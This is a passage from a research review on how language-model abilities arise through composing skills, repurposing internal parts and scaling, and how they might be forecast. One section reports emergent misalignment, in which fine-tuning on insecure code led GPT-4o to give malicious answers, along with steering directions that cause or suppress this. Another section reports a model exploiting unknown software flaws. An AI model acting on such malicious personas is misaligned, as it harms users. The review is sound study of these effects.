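C = the largest value, over all situations, of (how often the situation arises in a correct solution ÷ its share of single-operation practice)

Under their assumptions, the chance of failing the whole task is at most Cε, where ε is the error rate on single operations. When single-operation practice matches real solutions perfectly, C equals the number of steps, so a model with a 1 per cent error rate fails a ten-step task at most 10 per cent of the time. A mismatch can make this guarantee worthless. Suppose a situation accounts for 10 per cent of the steps in real solutions but only 0.1 per cent of practice. A model that always fails in that situation could still score 99.9 per cent on single operations. If the situation arises independently at each step, about 65 per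 cent of ten-step tasks will include it.

This also means q may be lower inside a solution than in isolation. The simple formula treats an operation as equally hard wherever it occurs, but the output of one step can be an unusual input for the next.

How well separately practised skills combine also seems to depend on the subject. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69 per cent on individual mathematical skills but in almost all cases failed problems that required two of them. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by contrast, a model that wrote programs to simulate moving objects went from almost no success to 60–70 per cent on some combinations it had not practised. The researchers suggest that code is easier because a program can often join two existing modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new plan.

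Seeing steps in sequence during pretraining can also matter. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their model saw one reduction immediately follow another. Models that saw many such runs learned to merge steps earlier and more often. A control model saw about as many reductions in total but fewer in a row, and developed far fewer merged steps. Two base models might therefore perform each step equally well but differ in how easily they learn to combine them.

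A model that has learned to combine some skills may still struggle to combine others. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a 2-billion-parameter model 119 text-processing commands separately, then trained it to join some of them into sequences. The model got 88 per cent of new sequences right when they contained only commands from this second stage of training. Its accuracy fell to 73 per cent when one command was not from that stage and to 46 per cent when none were, although the model had learned every command individually and kept practising each one.

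### Three kinds of obstacle

In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on two properties the model has before training starts. "Full-solution support" is how readily the model produces complete correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts. "Primitive coverage" is how well it carries out each required step when told which step to take. Together they define three regimes, plus one combination that suggests a measurement error.

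| | Complete solutions turn up | Complete solutions are very rare |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can do each step** | Amplification: reward makes existing successes more common | Composition-limited: the model needs help combining steps, such as worked examples or easier problems |
| **The model fails some steps** | Possible measurement error: the model may use other steps, or the tests may be faulty | Acquisition-limited: the model probably needs to learn the missing steps first |

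To place a model, Qu proposes starting with correct solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, and dividing each into steps. Researchers then sample the base model many times on the whole problem and check some of its successes for valid reasoning. They also test every step separately, giving the model the right intermediate result and telling it what to do next. If q(j) is its accuracy on step j,

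primitive coverage = the smallest q(j)

Qu uses the minimum because one unreliable step can ruin a solution, although this makes the measure sensitive to a single bad test. Researchers should take these measurements and set the thresholds between regimes before seeing the reinforcement learning results. Qu does not yet have a principled way to choose the thresholds.

Another test gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. If H(t) is its success rate,

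composition gap = H(t) − H(0)

In the opening example, with r at 0.5, supplying three of the four steps would raise success from 6 to about 50 per cent. But success would also rise for a model that always chose correctly and sometimes made mistakes in carrying out a step, because fewer steps would remain. Researchers therefore also need to compare different kinds of help, such as naming the next operation or giving only the current result.

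### The experiment with F and G

Qu tested these ideas with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem specified two to four operations and included both F and G. The model earned a reward only if every intermediate string was right.

Qu trained six versions of each of three small models. Some versions learned only F, and others learned both operations. Some versions in each group were then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples combining the two operations. All versions went through the same reinforcement learning, which Qu repeated three times. The table shows the average success rate per attempt on 150 new problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

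| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

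The models that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly, but none solved any of the new combinations in 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning did not help the two Qwen models.

Gemma improved, perhaps because reinforcement learning could build on rare successes it already had. Its training logs show that, before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. However, Qu looked for these successes only after seeing Gemma improve and doesn't report the same count for the Qwen models. The result does show that finding no successes on 150 test problems cannot rule out rare successes on other problems.

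A hundred worked combinations changed the outcome for both Qwen models, but only if they already knew F and G. After 300 combinations, models that had learned both operations succeeded on 19 to 96 per cent of attempts even before reinforcement learning, compared with at most 0.5 per cent for models that had learned only F.

Yet the tests for primitive coverage missed a necessary skill in the models that started with only F. After 300 combinations, these models still got G right at most 1 per cent of the time when Qu tested it alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their success rates to between 17 and 40 per cent. They had seen G only as part of a longer problem, so a request for G alone may have been unfamiliar.

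One comparison in the table makes primitive coverage look even less useful for prediction. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5 model that had learned F and then 300 combinations scored 39.9 per cent, while the one that had learned F and G and then 100 combinations scored 31.1 per cent. The first model had almost no measured ability to do G, but before reinforcement learning it had solved 9.3 per cent of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the second model's 7.3 per cent. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that testing the steps improves predictions based on full-solution support.

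### Producing the first successes

The need for an occasional success may also explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Yuan and colleagues. In another experiment by Krishnamurthy's group, a model learned to solve two kinds of arithmetic puzzle, then practised chains of three to five puzzles through reinforcement learning. It improved only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Yuan's model had no fine-tuning on combinations, but it practised two-function problems, which it could already solve occasionally. Krishnamurthy's model started with chains of at least three parts, where successes were probably much rarer. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

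Shin and colleagues' experiment with string functions supports it. Their model had learned chains of one or two operations and then attempted chains of five. Reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, even with twice the computing budget, so the model received no reward. The researchers then built worked examples by having the model do one operation at a time and passing each result to the next operation. Only 77 per cent of these examples were correct, but briefly fine-tuning the model on them was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

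No person or stronger model had to solve the five-step problems. The researchers supplied only the order of the steps and a way to pass results along, and the model completed each step using skills it already had. But the model can still pass on its own errors. When Shin and colleagues built answers to multi-step factual questions in the same way, 45 per cent were correct for a 2-billion-parameter model and 65 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter one.

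Training on short combinations also helps larger models with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Training on these pairs, rather than on the original problems, raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 per cent in a 30-billion-parameter one. These models could already solve many three-part problems, so the gain is closer to Qu's amplification than to learning a combination from scratch.

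### Skills are not circuits

These experiments show that a model can have a skill that a new ability requires and still be unable to use it for that ability. Most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and tasks whose steps the researchers had defined. By contrast, a mathematical proof can often be broken into steps in several ways, and a larger model will have seen many more combinations of skills in pretraining. The numbers of examples in these studies, such as Cheng's fifty or Qu's hundred, are therefore weak evidence of how much training a large commercial model would need.

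They also measure what models can do without showing which parts do it. Yuan's model could apply f and g before it could apply f(g(x)), but reinforcement learning might have either connected the old circuits for f and g or built a new circuit for the combination. The merged steps in Abdulsalam's experiment make the second possibility easy to imagine, because a model that rewrites "bae" as "a" may have learned a new rule that gives the same result without computing the intermediate "bc".

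Ablation could distinguish the two. If the model reuses the components that computed f before it learned to combine functions, ablating them should break both f and f(g(x)) but leave combinations without f intact. Cheng and colleagues suggest a similar next step for their own model: finding the attention heads for recall and for reading, then seeing how reinforcement learning recombines them.

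## Have surprising capabilities been traced to repurposed parts?

In the experiments on combining skills, researchers chose the tasks in advance and knew which steps each one needed. No one had identified the steps in advance for the abilities that have caused the most surprise. For several of these abilities, people have suggested that the model drew on something it already had. The evidence for this ranges from experiments on single directions to a sentence in a company's announcement.

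### Bad advice and fictional villains

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect mostly disappeared when they presented the same code in training as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it.

Nobody had trained GPT-4o to be malicious in general, and the breadth of the change was unexpected. But this is more a change in behaviour than a new capability. GPT-4o could presumably already write a villain's lines on request, and fine-tuning made it answer like a villain without being asked.

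In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network for finding features, to see what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared how active each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active and steered the model with each.

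The feature with the strongest effect is, in ordinary text, most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. So the direction could already produce the behaviour before the bad training, whereas the backtracking direction had no such effect in its base model. Several of the other leading features were most active in sarcastic text.

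Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, because this helps it predict what each would say. A bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening the model's representation of such a character is an easy way for training to make bad advice more likely, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely.

Some of their other results fit this account. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed in much the same way, so the effect is not simply a loss of safety training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused misalignment in another model, even though a reward is just a score, with no malicious text to imitate. Training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to reverse almost all of the misalignment that insecure code had caused, which would be surprising if the original fine-tuning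 had built a complex new mechanism.

The account also requires the feature to have had an earlier use. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned. When they traced the features to a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Predicting such stories is a plausible earlier use, although pretraining a model without them would be a more direct test.

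Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether emergent misalignment depends on an existing representation. Nadaf ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the residual stream reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find a small subspace for each of four unrelated topics. The four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

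Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to a model that had not received the bad training caused misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of its answers.

Nadaf's experiment comes close to the hardest test of repurposing, blocking a part during training to see whether the ability still develops. However, removing the subspace also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so the model may have stayed aligned only because it had no bad behaviour to generalise. The model had also been through post-training before Nadaf extracted the subspace, so the subspace may have formed after pretraining.

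*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the differences between its personas' questionnaire answers. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift towards a bad character could happen without this damage.

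If Wang and colleagues are right, emergent misalignment is mostly an existing behaviour becoming more common. Whether it is also repurposing depends on whether answering users and predicting a villain's dialogue count as different tasks.

### Reports of injected concepts

Some models can report that a steering vector has been added to their residual stream, even though ordinary training never involves adding one and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calculated vectors for concepts such as "bread", added them to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, and asked whether the models detected an injected thought.

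With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. A response counted only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so the model could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. The injections didn't make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions more often, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing.

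Since the models had never encountered injections in training, Lindsey reasons that the mechanism "must have developed for some other functional purpose", which would make it an exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense. Lindsey suspects that there are several narrow circuits, some "possibly piggybacking on non-introspective mechanisms". For example, models can often detect when an experimenter has inserted a word into their earlier answer. They may do this by comparing the word with what they had predicted. Tracking how predictable a text is also helps with ordinary prediction. Lindsey did not trace the circuits, so these explanations are guesses.

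In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects vectors injected into its activations. "Gate" features in later layers push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injected vector activates features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Returning the leading gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

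Many of the evidence carriers have ordinary uses. For example, a feature for geological terms helps suppress the gate when the injected concept is granite. This part of the mechanism looks like reuse. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and ablating the leading ones reduces detection only modestly, so it is hard to show that the ability depends on any particular one.

The gates seem to have developed later, during post-training. Without post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one, and its leading gate responded much less to injections. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, supervised fine-tuning didn't produce the ability to detect injections. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. It still appeared when this stage was repeated with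 any one subject left out of the training data, so no single subject was necessary.

Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism, which would make it new, but part of it may be older. Many of the gates are active around ordinary negative answers, so preference training may have adapted an existing way of saying "no". Ablating the gate features in the base model would show whether it already used them to answer ordinary questions.

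Post-trained models also have more of this ability than they usually show. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 points. Even without the document, the middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the final layers.

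Different components matter when a model has to report where an injection occurred. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked three models to identify the position. The models were right 44 to 66 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. One group of attention heads affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it chose. When the researchers gave the two groups activations from injections at different positions, the answer matched the position given to the router heads about 40 per cent of the time and the position given to the other group less than 5 per cent of the time.

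Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much, but their task didn't require moving information about a position to the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues compare router heads to retrieval heads, which find relevant passages in a long text. If the same heads did both jobs, this would be a good candidate for repurposing. However, the comparison is based on how the heads behave in the injection task, not on a test of whether they also retrieve text.

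Zou and colleagues also discuss critics who think the models are only detecting anomalies rather than introspecting. If the critics are right, repurposing would be more likely, because a circuit that detects when something doesn't fit its context would help predict ordinary text. On present evidence, the ability seems to combine old concept features with gates that post-training at least partly built.

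### From text to images

In 2021, Kevin Lu and colleagues took a transformer trained only on text and froze its attention and MLP weights. They then trained little more than its input and output layers on other kinds of data, including images and proteins. It performed about as well as transformers with all their weights trained on that data.

The order of uses is unusually clear here, because the frozen weights had learned only from text and could not change afterwards. But the experiment treats most of the network as a single part, so it doesn't show which attention heads were responsible for the performance or what they had previously done with text. A frozen network may also help with a new task even if it never did anything relevant before. Even random weights combine inputs in many ways, and a trained output layer can select the helpful combinations. The advantage of text-trained weights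 over random ones is therefore better evidence of reuse than good performance alone.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) varied the mixture of text in pretraining to study how text prepares a model for vision. It found that models acquire visual abilities before they see any images, and concluded that reasoning skills learned from text transfer to vision. It also suggests that developers could choose text to cultivate visual abilities. If that works, developers will be able to predict an ability that once seemed surprising, even without knowing which parts of the model produce it.

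Language can also help vision without any reuse of parts. *TextTeacher* (2026) uses targets from a frozen text model to guide the training of a vision model, then discards the text model. The vision model becomes more accurate, although none of its parts processed text. A benefit from language training therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has repurposed its language circuits.

Lu's frozen network, connected to the images by new layers, is still a reasonable example of repurposing a whole network. Current models that accept images and text are harder to classify because developers often keep training their weights on images. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the circuits for the image and text versions of a task overlapped mainly at the last position, so any reuse may be strongest near the output.

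### Cyber skills in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws.

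This claim is narrower than saying the model had no relevant training. Programmers routinely look for bugs, and there is plenty of public text about computer security. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But the model could still have learned from its training data how to look for flaws.

How unexpected the skills were is also debatable. In one test, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The research organisation Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in developing exploits. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tracked such skills since 2023, also found a step up, but performance was already improving rapidly. A forecaster could therefore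 have predicted progress but underestimated its size.

Anthropic's account describes what the model can do but not which parts it uses. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the model's ability both to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and to combine those blocks into a complete attack. This fits the idea that a new ability can come from combining existing skills.

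However, a jump of this size doesn't require a new skill, because greater reliability at each step can sharply raise the success rate on a long task. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, which suggests it already had a weak form of the ability, so greater reliability may explain much of the improvement. But Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are different models, and we can't tell from their scores whether Mythos Preview used the same circuits more reliably or had new ones.

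### Protein design

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that a general-purpose language model can design new proteins using reasoning and code. Biologists normally use specialised models for this work. In the first laboratory test, 35 of 322 small proteins (10.9 per cent) bound to their intended targets.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a rate of 19 per cent. It adds that GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The first test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-6.2 could do the whole job alone. In a second test, the designers rewrote the sequences of the loops that nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, use to grip a target, and 128 of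 the 182 new versions still bound.

OpenAI calls the ability "intrinsic" because the models can generate designs without calling a specialised model. That doesn't show that the ability was untrained, because it leaves open what the models learned from. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that OpenAI acknowledges memorisation may have affected some of its benchmarks. Memorisation is less likely to explain success with new proteins in a laboratory, but 31 of the 35 successful small proteins bound to just three targets, all of which existing drugs also target, so published research on those targets may have helped.

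The models' written reasoning suggests that they combined existing skills from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. In one case, a model proposed how two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction. Written reasoning is weak evidence about a model's internal parts, since it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Some of the combining also happened outside the network, in the code the model ran, so even a complete map of its circuits would explain only part of how it produced a design.

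### How much is known about the mechanisms

The table sorts the cases by how much researchers have shown about what happens inside the models.

| Case | Did developers train for it? | Best-fitting route | Evidence about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Not for the broad change | Making an existing behaviour more common | Shown in part of the network: existing directions can cause it, though their origin is uncertain |
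| Reports of injected concepts | No | New construction fed by old features | Partly shown: researchers have traced a circuit but not its earlier uses |
| Text-trained networks on images | Only a few weights, in Lu's experiment | Repurposing | Partly shown: old weights serve a new use, but the important parts are unknown |
| Mythos Preview's cyber skills | Not explicitly | Combining skills or making them more reliable | Behaviour only |
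| GPT-6 protein design | Unclear | Combining skills | Behaviour only |

The best evidence of repurposing comes from emergent misalignment, but the methods favoured finding existing parts. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data because they expected the important representations to form then. The autoencoder would probably have missed an entirely new feature built by fine-tuning. Nadaf extracted the subspace before the bad training began, so it had to be an existing one. The steering and removal experiments show that these existing directions matter, but they don't show whether fine-tuning also built something new.

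Macar and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, so they could detect both old and new parts, and they found some of each. One such study is too little to estimate how often surprising abilities need new parts, but it is a reason to give less weight to evidence from methods that can only detect old ones.

The training data is more likely to have contained the skill in some of these cases than in others. Pretraining text includes villains, software flaws and protein research, so a model may have practised much of what looks untrained. Text can also describe steering vectors, but it gives a model no practice at detecting one in its own activations. The ability to report injected concepts is therefore the clearest example here of one that nobody trained for. It is also the case with the strongest evidence that new circuits formed, rather than existing ones being repurposed.

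## Can new capabilities be forecast from the parts a model already has?

Researchers looked for the parts behind emergent misalignment and introspective reports only after someone had noticed these behaviours. A forecaster has to start from the parts and predict an ability nobody has seen yet.

A new ability that mostly reuses parts a model already has may need little extra training. Researchers could test this by comparing models that have the relevant parts with models that lack them but predict text equally well. If both kinds needed the same amount of training, the parts would not be helping. Fast learning alone is weak evidence of reuse, because a model also learns quickly when it already has the whole ability but rarely shows it.

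The ability may also appear suddenly, because a single missing connection can keep the other parts from working together. But sudden jumps are possible under the repurposing hypothesis, not required, so smooth improvement wouldn't refute it. A jump wouldn't confirm it either, because new circuits can also produce jumps, as in grokking. Better evidence comes from checking when the relevant parts formed inside the network. If they formed along with the ability and not before it, the model did not repurpose them.

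The most useful prediction for a forecaster is that the ability should depend on particular parts, because researchers can look for those parts before the ability exists. If models without those parts gained the ability just as easily, that would count against the prediction.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of training computation. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued the following year that the suddenness might result from the choice of score. For example, if a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, raising accuracy on each token from 50 to 90 per cent raises the share of correct answers from 0.1 to 35 per cent. The score can therefore rise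 sharply without any abrupt change inside the model.

Later experiments suggest that both sides underestimated the role of chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they would see a jump in performance at whichever size first happened to produce a successful model.

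The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, so the choice of metric does not fully explain the split. They saw a similar split after resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of a small Qwen model 80 times and retraining it each time on news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the data, some copies scored near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more. Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average, so much of this difference came from learning to answer with a valid letter.

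In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The same ability appeared at different points in training for different seeds, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, so the jump was not an artefact of scoring.

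The researchers then took the checkpoint just before a jump and forced up to 16 attention heads to attend to the same positions as just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the network could already use the information those heads supplied. That fits the idea that a jump happens when the last missing part forms, although the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 training steps apart, so the rest of the network may not have been ready for long.

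The missing part itself looks new. Two of the attention heads that Baherwani and colleagues illustrate had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump, which suggests that they had no specific earlier use in that task. The researchers did not test whether the heads had been useful for other tasks. Still, the evidence suggests that sudden abilities in these small models come at least partly from newly learned parts.

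If the timing of a new ability depends on the random seed, even a forecaster who knows everything about the model's design and data can give only a probability that the ability will appear by a certain point. Citrate use in *E. coli* could likewise be forecast only as a probability.

### Forecasting when a part will form

It may be easier to predict the arrival of a part than the arrival of an ability. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads appear. If each training update uses B passages of C tokens, the number of updates needed is about

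U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed timing was 0.986, and the timing varied little when the researchers repeated six set-ups with two more seeds. A correlation can be this high over such a wide range even if some individual predictions have sizeable errors.

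The formula also has limits as a forecasting tool. Models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer never developed induction heads, probably because such short passages contain too few repeated pairs of words. The researchers also already knew what an induction head was and how to detect it. Their formula predicts when this known part will form, but not what the model will later use it for. For example, it doesn't predict that some induction heads later become function-vector heads, a change that Yin and Steinhardt had discovered by following heads through training.

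### The same sums in digits and in words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether shared parts predict performance. It tested 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 problems that involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers. Each problem was presented in digits, as in 44 + 22, and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

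To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers compared each problem x with a version x′ in which plus and minus were swapped. Like Li and Subramani, they estimated the effect of patching each neuron instead of running every patch. They scored each neuron by its estimated effect, at the end of the prompt, on how strongly the model prefers its answer to x over its answer to x′. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because using the correct answers would have picked out neurons that could produce the right result, and in Italian the model often relies on other neurons.

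The circuit for each format was the 1 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest average scores. The researchers then defined two measures:

- **Overlap** is the Jaccard index of a format's circuit and the digit circuit. It describes how one model handles one format.
- **Loading** is the sum of the scores of the digit circuit's neurons on a single problem. It describes how much the model relies on that circuit for that problem.

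| | Digits | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 87.4% | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Average overlap with the digit circuit | – | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | – | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 (not significant) |
| Median correlation of loading with a right answer, across problems | – | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Two random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. With a correlation of 0.75, overlap accounts for about 56 per cent of the variation in English accuracy between models. But 13 models are a small sample, and several belong to the same family. Larger models might also have both more overlap and higher accuracy for some other reason.

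The results for single problems have fewer alternative explanations, because they compare problems within the same model. In every case with at least 30 right answers, the model relied more on the digit circuit for the problems it got right. The researchers also checked their estimates by patching the circuit. In 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format they could test, the patch had a stronger effect on problems the model answered correctly. Random neurons predicted success much less well.

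### Why failure is easier to forecast than success

When a model barely used the digit circuit, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it used the circuit heavily, it was more likely to be right, but the result was also less certain. The researchers measured this uncertainty with entropy. For an outcome with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A problem with a 2 per cent chance of success has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and one with a 50 per cent chance has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum.

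This pattern is what one would expect if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient. To add forty-four and twenty-two, a model must turn the words into numbers, add them, and turn the result back into words. The adding neurons can't rescue a model that has misread forty-four as forty. If success without the circuit is almost impossible, then

P(success) ≈ P(circuit engaged) × P(success, given that it is engaged)

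If the first factor is close to zero, the second doesn't matter, but if the first is close to one, the forecast still depends on every other step. A forecaster can therefore predict failure if one necessary part is missing, but needs to know about all of them to predict success.

Part of this advantage comes from how often the models fail. Someone who predicted failure on every Italian problem would be right about 93 per cent of the time for a typical model, without looking at any neurons. The argument also requires that no other circuit can perform the same task. That seems roughly true of these sums, but Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each switch a model's answer. In such a case, the absence of one group would be weak evidence that the model will fail.

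Answer entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probabilities just before it starts to answer, takes much less work to compute than loading and often predicts as well or better. In de Varda and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B in English, loading accounted for 11.0 per cent of the variation in whether answers were right, and answer entropy for 11.9 per cent. The figures were 5.3 and 20.4 per cent in Spanish, and 6.0 and 11.1 per cent in Italian. Loading still added some information beyond answer entropy in all three languages. It also did at least as well as two classifiers that the researchers had trained on 2,000 digit problems to recognise when the model would be right. But answer entropy is the better starting point for someone who only wants to know which answers to trust.

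Calling this forecasting is also a stretch. The researchers calculated loading by running an existing model on the very problem whose outcome they wanted to predict, so they learned nothing about future models. They also tested a familiar ability in a new format. The method needs a version of the task that the model already does well. When the researchers identified Llama's circuit from digit problems the model had got wrong, loading on that circuit no longer predicted success on problems written in words. Code in a common programming language could serve as the reference for code in a rare one, but a wholly new ability has no easier version from which to identify a circuit.

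### Forecasts that ignore the parts

Most forecasters don't look inside models. The simplest method is to plot scores against pretraining loss or computation and extend the curve. This works well for averages. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted a larger model's average accuracy across many tasks, but its predictions for individual tasks were much noisier. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, varied wildly or showed no trend. They also compared two studies of the same tasks and found that details of the set-up could change the shape of the curve.

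*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper involving two of the same researchers, presents loss as a more promising guide. It relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when those abilities can't be predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the seed experiments, in which the retrained Qwen models' training losses formed one cluster but their multiple-choice results formed two. Loss may be a good guide to most abilities but a poor one to those a model is only just able to learn.

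#### Fine-tuning small models

Extending a curve is impossible when every existing model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way round this. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the jump in performance appeared in weaker models than before, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. They described this with

accuracy = A × max[E(D) − L, 0] + B

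E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where L is a model's pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E(D) is the loss at which performance starts to rise. A, B, C, k and α are constants that they fitted to the results. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

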